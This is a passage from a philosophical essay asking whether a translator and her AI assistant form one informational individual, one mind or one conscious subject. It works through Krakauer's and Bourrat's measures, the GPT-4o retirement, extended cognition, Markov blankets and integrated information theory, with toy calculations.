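Krakauer and colleagues deliberately leave reproduction out of their definition so that they can ask how individuality helps things replicate, which would be difficult if replication were part of the definition. They give ant colonies as an example of individuality without replication, writing that the colony as a whole does not replicate. This is a weak example, since ant colonies produce young queens that found new colonies.

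A business, which Krakauer already counts as an individual, is a better example. It can carry its routines and contracts forward for decades but ordinarily leaves no offspring, so it passes the informational test and fails the evolutionary one. The same is true of the translator and assistant who swap books every evening. Their pair has the largest excess of the five small systems but no descendants.

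Rainey's bacterial communities are the opposite case at the start of the experiment. Suppose that half the communities are yellow and half are green, and that a new community has its parent's colour 55 per cent of the time. If only the yellow ones reproduce, 55 per cent of the next generation is yellow instead of 50, so selection has an effect. But over a time step of one generation, a community carries forward only 1 − h(0.55) = 0.007 bits out of a possible 1. This is far from "close to maximal", so the community fails the informational test.

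The two criteria are still connected. Krakauer and colleagues treat inheritance as a message from parent to offspring, and a time step can be one generation. Heredity requires information to pass from parent to offspring, so the evolutionary criterion also requires some information to carry forward. When selection makes offspring resemble their parents more reliably, it also raises A* over a generation. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that their measures could identify "pre-individuals", which have low values, as well as fully developed individuals.

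### Bourrat's two tests

Counting a thing's offspring requires already knowing what counts as one thing. Bourrat therefore argues that variation, fitness and heredity cannot identify a new unit by themselves. An informational measure might fill this gap in the evolutionary criterion. Bourrat proposes two tests for a group that formed on a scaffold. Both use causal individuality (Â), the information that a system's next state carries about its present state when an experimenter has set the present state.

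The share test compares the larger system, S₂, with an accepted individual, S₁, measured before the transition:

Â(S₂) / H(Ŝ₂) ≥ Â(S₁) / H(Ŝ₁).

H(Ŝ) is the entropy of the states that the experimenter sets, so each ratio is the share of its information that the system retains. Dividing by H(Ŝ), like dividing A* by its maximum, stops size alone from raising the score. A very simple system can still score well, so Bourrat also suggests requiring a minimum entropy.

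The steadiness test sets the environment to each of its possible states, measures Â(S₂) each time and calculates the variance of the results:

Var(Â(S₂) | Ê = ê).

A system with low variance retains its information whatever the environment does, while one with high variance relies on a scaffold. Rainey calls the bacterial communities Darwinian from the start, but Bourrat would call such groups only "Darwinian-like" until they had endogenised their scaffold.

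We can apply the share test to the five small systems. The accepted individual is the translator before she had an assistant. At that time she kept her book every night, so she retained her whole bit, and her share was 1.

| System | Â(pair) | Bits set | Share retained | Share test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 2 | 2 | 1 | Pass |
| Exchange | 2 | 2 | 1 | Pass |
| Copyist | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Fail |
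| Common driver | 0 | 2 | 0 | Fail |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Fail |

The share test correctly rejects the common driver, and it rejects the copyist because the notes retain nothing that we write into them. All five systems pass the steadiness test with a variance of zero. The common driver passes because its Â is zero whatever the contract's terms. The steadiness test is therefore useful only together with the share test.

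Two strangers pass both tests. They retain a share of 1, the same as the translator alone, and nothing in the environment changes this. The tests therefore do not exclude arbitrary unions. A less predictable reference makes the share test even easier to pass. A translator who switches books on 10 per cent of nights has a share of 0.531. Adding one unchanging bit on a hard disk raises the share to 0.766, so she and the disk pass.

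Bourrat intends the tests for groups whose members already interact, and intends the share test to establish only potential individuality. Bourrat also admits that the measure cannot distinguish a whole organism from half of one, and suggests looking for the coarsest description at which Â is highest. That would favour a whole rabbit over half a rabbit, but it would also favour the pair of strangers over either stranger alone. Also requiring a positive causal excess would exclude the strangers and keep the exchange.

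### A pair that depends on a company

The translator's assistant runs on a company's servers, and the company decides which model answers her. Both the servers and the decision are part of the environment, so the steadiness test requires changing them. An experimenter can't easily do that, but OpenAI made such a change for ChatGPT users when it withdrew GPT-4o.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, but restored it as an option within days, after protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that it had improved its newer models and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. From September 2025, even when a user had chosen GPT-4o, ChatGPT could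 switch to another model in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts about the August removal of GPT-4o. About 13 per cent described practical reliance on the model, such as for work, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who adapted easily had little reason to join a protest. The posts show that the company's decision disrupted some people's routines, but not how much information any pair carried forward before or after it.

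These users kept much of what they had built up, because existing conversations and projects moved to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If the pair consists of a person and the stored text, the retirement changed the pair's environment but not its state. Whether the pair passes the steadiness test then depends on how the new model uses that text.

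The exchange of books illustrates the possible cases. The translator and the assistant's queue hold one bit each, and the company's choice of model is part of E. We assume that if the service closes, the queue disappears and the translator picks her next book at random. The last column gives the variance when we compare each case with the original model and weight the two equally.

| State of the environment | Â(pair) | Variance |
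|---|---|---|
| The original model runs | 2 | – |
| A successor runs, and each transfer goes wrong 10 per cent of the time | 1.062 | 0.22 |
| A successor runs and always queues the opposite book | 2 | 0 |
| The service closes | 0 | 1 |

The successor that always queues the opposite book passes the test perfectly because, as with the translator who switched books every night, a fully predictable change loses no information. The translator would still notice the change on the first evening. Wu concluded from 61,846 posts that users do not necessarily find a newer version an effective replacement, but a new model with a different personality could leave the score unchanged even if its users felt that they had lost their partner.

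Closing the service has a much larger effect, but the result depends on how we weight the two conditions. If the service is unavailable one day in a hundred, and we weight the conditions by how often they occur, the variance falls from 1 to 0.04. Bourrat doesn't specify the weights or how low the variance has to be.

The result also depends on which environments we include. If every possible environment counted, no organism would pass, since none could survive in all of them. The translator, for example, would die without air. A fairer version would include only environments in which the accepted individual, here the translator, remains intact. If the service closed, the translator would still be an individual, but the pair would not. By that standard, a pair that depends on a company's servers is a scaffolded aggregate, however much information it carries forward while the servers run.

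*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users tried to reduce this dependence shortly before the retirement by building their own versions. A version that uses OpenAI's developer interface would still depend on OpenAI. A translator who ran a model with public weights on her own computer would still need electricity, but no single company could end the pair by retiring a model.

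Retirements also affect the inherited-AI route. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days before its retirement. If every model lasted that long, a human generation of 25 years would span about 14 models. The translator's daughter could inherit the notes, but probably not the model that helped write them. Any lasting line of descent would therefore have to pass through the notes and depend on later models reading them in much the same way.

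## Whether one informational individual is also one mind or one conscious subject

If translators passed their assistants' notes down to their children, and each translator and assistant together carried far more information forward than they did separately, the pair might count as an individual by both the informational and the evolutionary criterion. This would not show that the pair thinks or feels as one. Philosophers and neuroscientists have other ways of drawing the boundaries of a mind, and three of their accounts apply to systems that extend beyond the skull.

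### A notebook as part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas most people would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory, and that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. Under their parity test, if something outside the head does a job that we would call cognitive if it happened inside, it is part of the person's cognition. According to *Enacting Media*, the device has to be reliable, trustworthy and accessible to qualify.

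The translator's AI assistant meets these conditions only in part. The translator consults its glossary all day and accepts the entries without question, much the way Otto uses his notebook. But she reads its proposed translations critically and rejects many of them, as people do with a colleague's suggestions rather than their own memories. On this account, the glossary could be part of her mind while the rest of the assistant is not.

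Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems, and that we should judge AI's threats and promises in that light. Others doubt that generative AI fits this pattern. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for writing or designing with such a system, because the result is neither wholly directed from within nor simply the work of an extended process. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI can reduce students' cognitive activity by doing the work for them. When it does this, it is a poor candidate for being part of their thinking.

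Extended cognition would not make the pair a new mind. Otto and his notebook have only one mind, Otto's. If the glossary is part of the translator's memory, it extends her mind without adding another. The argument can also treat the AI system as the one being extended. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* discusses human-extended machine cognition, in which an AI system draws on people as outside resources. Extended cognition therefore requires a prior view about whose mind is being extended, and the information measures do not supply one because they treat both members alike.

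Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further and argue that researchers should model AI as part of the user's self. They suggest that mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI system's, over repeated interaction, could indicate how closely the two are coupled. But as with the simulated user and chatbot, mutual information could be high only because the person and the system respond to the same facts.

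### The coupling objection

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa hold that arguments like the one about Otto commit the fallacy of treating a close causal connection to a mind as enough to make something part of it. A pencil does not do mathematics just because a mathematician is using it. They think that cognition requires states with non-derived content, meaning states that represent something without relying on anybody's conventions. The ink in Otto's notebook represents the museum's address only because people agree on how to read it. The same is true of the assistant's stored notes, at least while they sit in a file.

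On the point about content, Clark replies that some thoughts inside the head also depend on convention, as when someone solves a problem by picturing a diagram. That seems right to me, but it doesn't address the more general objection about coupling.

In *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension* (2014), Orestis Palermos answers the general complaint with an argument from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. When one system affects another without being affected in return, we can describe the first as an input and the second as responding to it. That description fails when each continually changes the other, because neither has inputs that are independent of its own behaviour. What the translator receives from the assistant, for example, already depends on what she did a moment ago. Palermos concludes that we then have to posit one larger system that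 includes both.

Of the five small systems, only the exchange, in which the two swap books every evening, has influence in both directions and so meets this criterion.

Feedback is very common, though. A thermostat and the room it heats affect each other continually, and so do two people arguing. Palermos can accept that each pair is one system. But Adams and Aizawa ask whether every part of the system is cognitive, and a feedback loop alone cannot show that. I think Palermos has given a good reason to call the translator and her assistant one system when they work in close alternation, but has not settled whether the assistant's half is thinking.

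### A computer mouse that stops working

Most of this debate relies on thought experiments, but Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) tried to detect the merger of a person and a tool in a record of movement. Their paper, *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, took its prediction from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Someone hammering well focuses on the nail and hardly notices the hammer, which is "ready-to-hand". If the hammer starts to fail, the person starts to notice it.

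The experiment used a computer mouse in place of the hammer. Six students each played a game in six one-minute trials. While counting backwards aloud by threes, they moved a pointer to herd a dot that kept moving away from it. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped around its proper position for three seconds, and then the mouse worked normally again. A marker on the ring finger recorded how the hand moved.

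The researchers studied the small irregularities in that movement. In 1/f noise, also called pink noise, each fluctuation is correlated with ones long before it, whereas in white noise the fluctuations are independent. Some psychologists take 1/f noise as a sign of "interaction-dominant" dynamics, in which the components alter one another's behaviour so thoroughly that none of them has a fixed function. They reason that if the hand's movements show 1/f noise while the mouse works and lose it when the mouse fails, then the mouse was part of such a system.

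To measure the correlation, they first computed a running total of the hand's accelerations. They cut this total into windows of n samples, fitted a straight line in each window, and calculated the typical distance F(n) between the line and the data. They repeated this with other window sizes. If F(n) grows in proportion to n^α, the exponent α describes the memory in the signal. It is 0.5 for white noise and 1 for ideal 1/f noise.

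The exponent fell significantly during the fault, to barely above 0.5, the level of white noise, and then recovered. Dotov and colleagues had hoped for a complete change to white noise. They attribute the partial change to having tuned the fault so that people could still play. In a second experiment, they analysed nine of 13 students. The fault lasted six seconds, and the students counted significantly more slowly during it.

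A year later, in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, the same three researchers (Nie, Dotov and Chemero, 2011) weakened their earlier inference by accepting that a system of separate components can also produce 1/f noise. They therefore reanalysed the recordings for multifractality, which they regarded as better evidence of interaction dominance. A signal is multifractal if describing it takes a range of exponents instead of one. The average width of the range was 0.236 before the fault, 0.202 in the section that contained it, and 0.199 afterwards.

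The drop was barely statistically significant. Its cause is harder to establish because the width did not recover when the mouse started working again. Nie and colleagues had not predicted this and suggest that the fault was taxing. They rule out fatigue because the width did not change from one trial to the next, but fatigue could still build up within each minute and fade between trials. Every recorded trial included a fault, so there is no minute of uninterrupted play for comparison. The sections they analysed were also 15 seconds long, so the mouse was working for four fifths of the section "with the fault".

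*Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017) reports two further experiments by largely the same team, using a stronger fault. During the fault, people played worse but remembered more irrelevant features of the game, as expected if their attention had moved from the task to the equipment. The second experiment replicated the first, so the effect on attention looks fairly solid. Multifractal measures in the second experiment again indicated that the mouse was less integrated during the fault.

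Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022), in *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, tested 74 students on a similar herding game with no fault introduced. About half used a mouse, and the others moved the pointer with a gloved hand tracked by cameras. For each recording, the researchers generated 40 artificial ones with the same linear correlations but no interaction between fast and slow fluctuations. The real recording was significantly more multifractal than its artificial counterparts in 187 of 190 cases with the mouse and 174 of 180 with the hand. The range of exponents was wider with the mouse, which Pratviel and colleagues think may reflect a system extended to include it. However, the mouse's weight or its friction against the table could also change how the hand accelerates. And because the difference between real and artificial recordings appeared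 in nearly every case, with or without the mouse, it is of little use for detecting when a tool has become part of the system.

A more basic criticism is about what researchers choose to record. In *Bee-ing In the World*, by Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand, ten students in virtual reality followed a bee with their gaze. The bee soon became invisible, so they had to follow its buzzing, and for 12 seconds the sound gave no clue to its position. The researchers recorded the angle between the gaze and the bee, and calculated an exponent closely related to α. The exponent averaged 0.33 when the students could see and hear the bee, 0.52 when they could only hear it, and 0.68 when they could not locate it at all.

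This is the reverse of the pattern with the mouse. If we read every value above 0.5 as a sign of unity, we would have to conclude that people were most unified with the bee when they had lost it. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because their variable measures task error, not hand movement. They argue that a person never really separates from the surroundings and that only the character of the interaction changes. Someone with a faulty mouse still interacts with it, moving it in ways suited to finding out what is wrong.

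The mouse experiments are stronger than most evidence about real pairs in one respect, because the researchers intervened. When they broke the link, the hand's movements changed, so the mouse's behaviour affected the hand. But a singer would also falter if the pianist began to hit wrong notes, and few people would infer that the two had shared a mind until then. The experiments also recorded only one side, so they cannot show how much information the hand and the pointer carried forward together beyond what each carried alone.

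Collecting enough data to apply the method to a chatbot would be slow. The game updated its screen every 35 milliseconds, which gives about 1,700 rounds of action and response in one minute. A translator who exchanges one message a minute with her AI assistant would need more than 28 hours to complete as many rounds. Her typing would provide data faster. A doctoral project presented at the University of Oslo found that multifractal patterns in mouse and keyboard use can predict how engaged people are with a task. But engagement does not show that a person and a tool share one mind, since people can be deeply engaged with a novel too.

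### Markov blankets

The second account defines a boundary by statistical independence. A Markov blanket is a set of variables b that separates the inside of a system, i, from everything outside, x. Once we know the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

p(i, x | b) = p(i | b) p(x | b), or equivalently I(i; x | b) = 0.

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables in the 1980s. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to define the boundary of living and thinking things. He divided the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For the translator at her desk, what appears on the screen is a sensory state and what she types is an active state.

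On this definition she has her own blanket, and the assistant is outside it. The pair can also have one, made up of whatever connects them to editors, publishers and the web. Friston's followers welcome such nesting, and Clark has argued that blankets can expand to include tools, which would reconcile them with extended minds. But if both blankets exist, finding the larger one does not show that the two have become one mind.

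Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Pearl's blankets belong to a model and help a statistician decide which variables to ignore, whereas Friston's are supposed to be boundaries in the world. Treating the first kind as the second requires assuming that the model has the right variables and that its independences correspond to real boundaries, which the mathematics cannot establish.

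Whether a researcher finds a blanket can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose that an editor chooses one of two books and enters it in a calendar, with a 10 per cent chance of entering the wrong one, and that the translator has the same chance of misreading the entry. Given the calendar entry, the translator's book is independent of the editor's choice, so the calendar is a blanket between them. A researcher who studied the same office but never recorded the calendar would find 0.320 bits of mutual information between the two and no blanket.

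The condition also gives strange results for the small systems, because it compares inside and outside at one moment. In the exchange, the translator's present book and the assistant's present queue are independent, so I(H;M) is 0 and no blanket is needed to separate them. The condition therefore counts them as just as separate as the two strangers, although each completely determines what the other does next. In the common driver case, the contract is a blanket between the translator and the notes. In the copyist case, the translator and the notes always match and no third variable explains the match, so no blanket separates them.

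Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and another colleague replied to the general charge in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They say that their theory is openly a model, and that modelling a system as if it had a boundary and made inferences across it is ordinary scientific practice. The reply is reasonable, but if the blanket belongs to the model, then finding one around a person and an AI system shows only that we can usefully describe the two together, which the theory of individuality already allowed.

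### Integrated information and the effect of a cut

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, is the only one of the three that is directly about consciousness. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in a way that would be lost under any division into separate pieces. The excess over the parts derives from early versions of this idea. The current version, which Larissa Albantakis and colleagues published in 2023, is based on what would happen if the system were cut.

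Cutting a connection means replacing whatever passes along it with random noise. We then compare how probable the system's next state is with the connection intact and with it cut. We do the same for the previous state, and search all the ways of dividing the system for the cut that makes the least difference. Integrated information is the size of that difference. We can cut influence in one direction only, so if one part of a system influences another and gets nothing back, there is always a cut that makes no difference.

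In the exchange, the translator's next book is certain as long as the link from the assistant works. If noise replaces the link, that book has a probability of one half. The loss is log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. The table gives this simplified calculation for all five systems.

| System | Cut from assistant to translator | Cut from translator to assistant | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
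| Exchange | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copyist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Common driver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the exchange passes this test, just as only the exchange has the feedback loops Palermos requires. The cut gives zero for the exclusive-or system, which had an excess of 1 bit even though its coin retains nothing. It also gives zero when an editor's coin makes both parties switch or both stay, another case in which the excess was positive.

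The theory also handles the version of the exchange in which both parties remember what they handed over, where the excess fell to −2. Those memories receive information but pass none on, so cutting their outputs changes nothing. The translator, assistant and memories together therefore score zero, while the two books alone still score 1. This places the boundary around the part that does the exchanging and leaves the memories outside.

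The theory applies to physical hardware, here the translator's neurons and the assistant's transistors, whereas the analysis above treats a book and a queue as if they were physical parts. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argued in 2015 that a conventional computer would have very little integrated information whatever program it ran, because of how its circuits are wired. By their argument, the assistant's computer would not have more integrated information because the assistant's notes were about the translator.

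### Why the person at the keyboard remains the conscious unit

The candidates for a conscious subject overlap. They include the translator's brain, half of her brain, her brain with one neuron missing, and her brain together with a data centre. To avoid counting many subjects in every head, the theory adds an exclusion rule. Among candidates that share any parts, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.

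Suppose that the weakest cut inside the translator's brain would lose 1,000 units of integrated information, and that cutting her off from the assistant would lose 5. A system's score is the loss from its weakest cut, so the brain scores 1,000 and the combined system scores at most 5. Because the two overlap and the brain scores higher, the theory excludes the combined system, so the translator remains a conscious subject but the pair does not count as one. Tononi and Koch likewise say that people in conversation do not form a joint mind in addition to their own.

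Nobody can calculate the value for a human brain, so the numbers are invented, but their order is plausible. The translator types at 10 bits per second and reads at up to 45, so in a tenth of a second she sends the assistant about 1 bit and receives fewer than 5. The two halves of her brain communicate through roughly 200 million nerve fibres. According to the theory, cutting those fibres can leave two conscious subjects in one skull.

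The theory does not rule out a merger in principle. Koch has described a bridge between two brains that gradually gains capacity. At some point the joint system would have more integrated information than either brain alone, and one subject would replace the two. For a person and a machine to merge, the machine's hardware would also have to be highly integrated, and text on a screen would not be a strong enough connection.

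Integrated information theory differs most from the information theory of individuality over whether one individual can exist inside another. Krakauer and colleagues allow this, but integrated information theory's exclusion rule forbids it for conscious subjects. If a person and an AI assistant became a single subject, the person would no longer be a subject herself. Anyone who uses integrated information theory to claim that people are merging with their chatbots is therefore also claiming that those people have lost their own consciousness.

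The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel regards that consequence as a reason to reject the rule. A tiny gain in the integration of some larger system could suddenly end a person's experience, while the person went on talking as before. The best-known objection to the theory as a whole comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted the result and said, consistently with his theory, that such a grid would be conscious. But someone who can't believe that would need a reason other than the theory to conclude that a person and a chatbot are not one subject.

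### From one individual to one subject

The measures of individuality apply to viruses, ant colonies and tornadoes, but the researchers who proposed them do not say that any of these has experiences. Inferring a shared consciousness from a high score therefore requires another premise. The simplest would be that anything that carries information from its past into its future is conscious. This would make even an unused hard disk conscious, and I know of nobody who defends it.

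A more serious premise is that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of or how far apart its parts are. Schwitzgebel argues that if materialists are right about minds, the United States is probably conscious, since it takes in information, monitors itself and responds flexibly. Someone who accepts this could hardly deny that a translator and her assistant are one conscious subject just because they don't share a body. But to claim that they are one, they would still have to show that the pair has the right organisation, and A* measures only how well one state predicts the next.

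Others think that experience requires a living, self-maintaining body. On their view, the human and the AI system could be one conscious subject only if the pair kept itself in existence as an organism does, and it doesn't meet that condition as long as a company can switch off the AI system.

Clark is more willing than most to extend the mind beyond the head, but does not extend consciousness. In a 2009 paper, *Spreading the Joy?*, Clark concluded that the machinery of consciousness is probably still all in the head, because experience may depend on fast, dense signalling that the connection to the outside world is too slow to support. Some philosophers of perception disagree and locate experience in the whole loop of sensing and acting. They would still need an argument that the loop through a chatbot is more like the loop through one's eyes than like reading a letter.

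### Moral status and responsibility

Many philosophers, including Peter Singer, hold that a being has moral status if it can suffer or enjoy things. On their view, whether the pair has moral status depends on whether it is conscious. Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) defends the wider view that every living organism has a good of its own that we ought to respect. A pair might qualify if having a good of its own were enough, without being alive. But A* is just as high for a pair whose routine is ruining the translator's health as for one whose routine suits her, so it doesn't measure what would be good for the pair.

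Extended cognition supports a different conclusion. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. J. Adam Carter and Palermos developed this idea in 2016, arguing that if minds do extend into devices, damaging such a device can be a personal assault. If the glossary is part of the translator's memory, a company that deletes it has injured her, and no second bearer of moral status is involved. This seems to me to describe what some users felt when GPT-4o disappeared better than the idea that a joint being had died.

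Responsibility raises a more practical problem. Suppose a contract the translator produced with her assistant contains an error that costs the client money. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018) argue in *The Over-Extended Mind* that in an interaction-dominant system the tool is a constituent and not merely a cause, and that nobody can then separate what each component contributed. This could make it difficult or impossible to say who is responsible for the error.

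They give a counterexample. A blind person's cane can become part of how that person moves and perceives, but if its owner hits a passer-by with it, the owner is clearly to blame. They think this may be different when the tool contains algorithms that help solve the problem. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts for American judges which defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared its predictions for more than 10,000 people in one Florida county with what they later did. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled a higher risk.

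The example shows why responsibility matters here, but it does not show that the judge and the AI system have merged. A judge who reads a score and then decides is not in a rapid feedback loop like the one between a hand and a mouse, and Meacham and Prado Casanova present no measurements of judges. Even when the causes of a decision are hard to separate, that does not settle who should answer for the result. When a firm's decision emerges from many people's work, courts still hold somebody to account, often by asking who had a duty to check.

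The pair itself could be responsible only if it were an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. They think that some companies meet these conditions. Other philosophers hold that only the members of a group can ever be responsible. The translator meets all three conditions without her assistant, so even someone who agrees with List and Pettit has little reason to move the responsibility from her to the pair.

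Gutoreva and colleagues count AI as part of the self but leave goals and moral judgement to the human. They are proposing how people ought to divide the work, which may not be how people actually divide it, since the researchers also worry about users who hand over their judgement without noticing.

Meacham and Prado Casanova want designers to deliberately interrupt the flow of information between person and tool, so that the person notices the tool again. The translator's assistant could, for instance, make her confirm each clause about liability before it fills in the rest. Such interruptions also disrupt the person's task. In the few seconds when the mouse malfunctioned, the students in the experiment almost stopped counting, and some forgot to start again.
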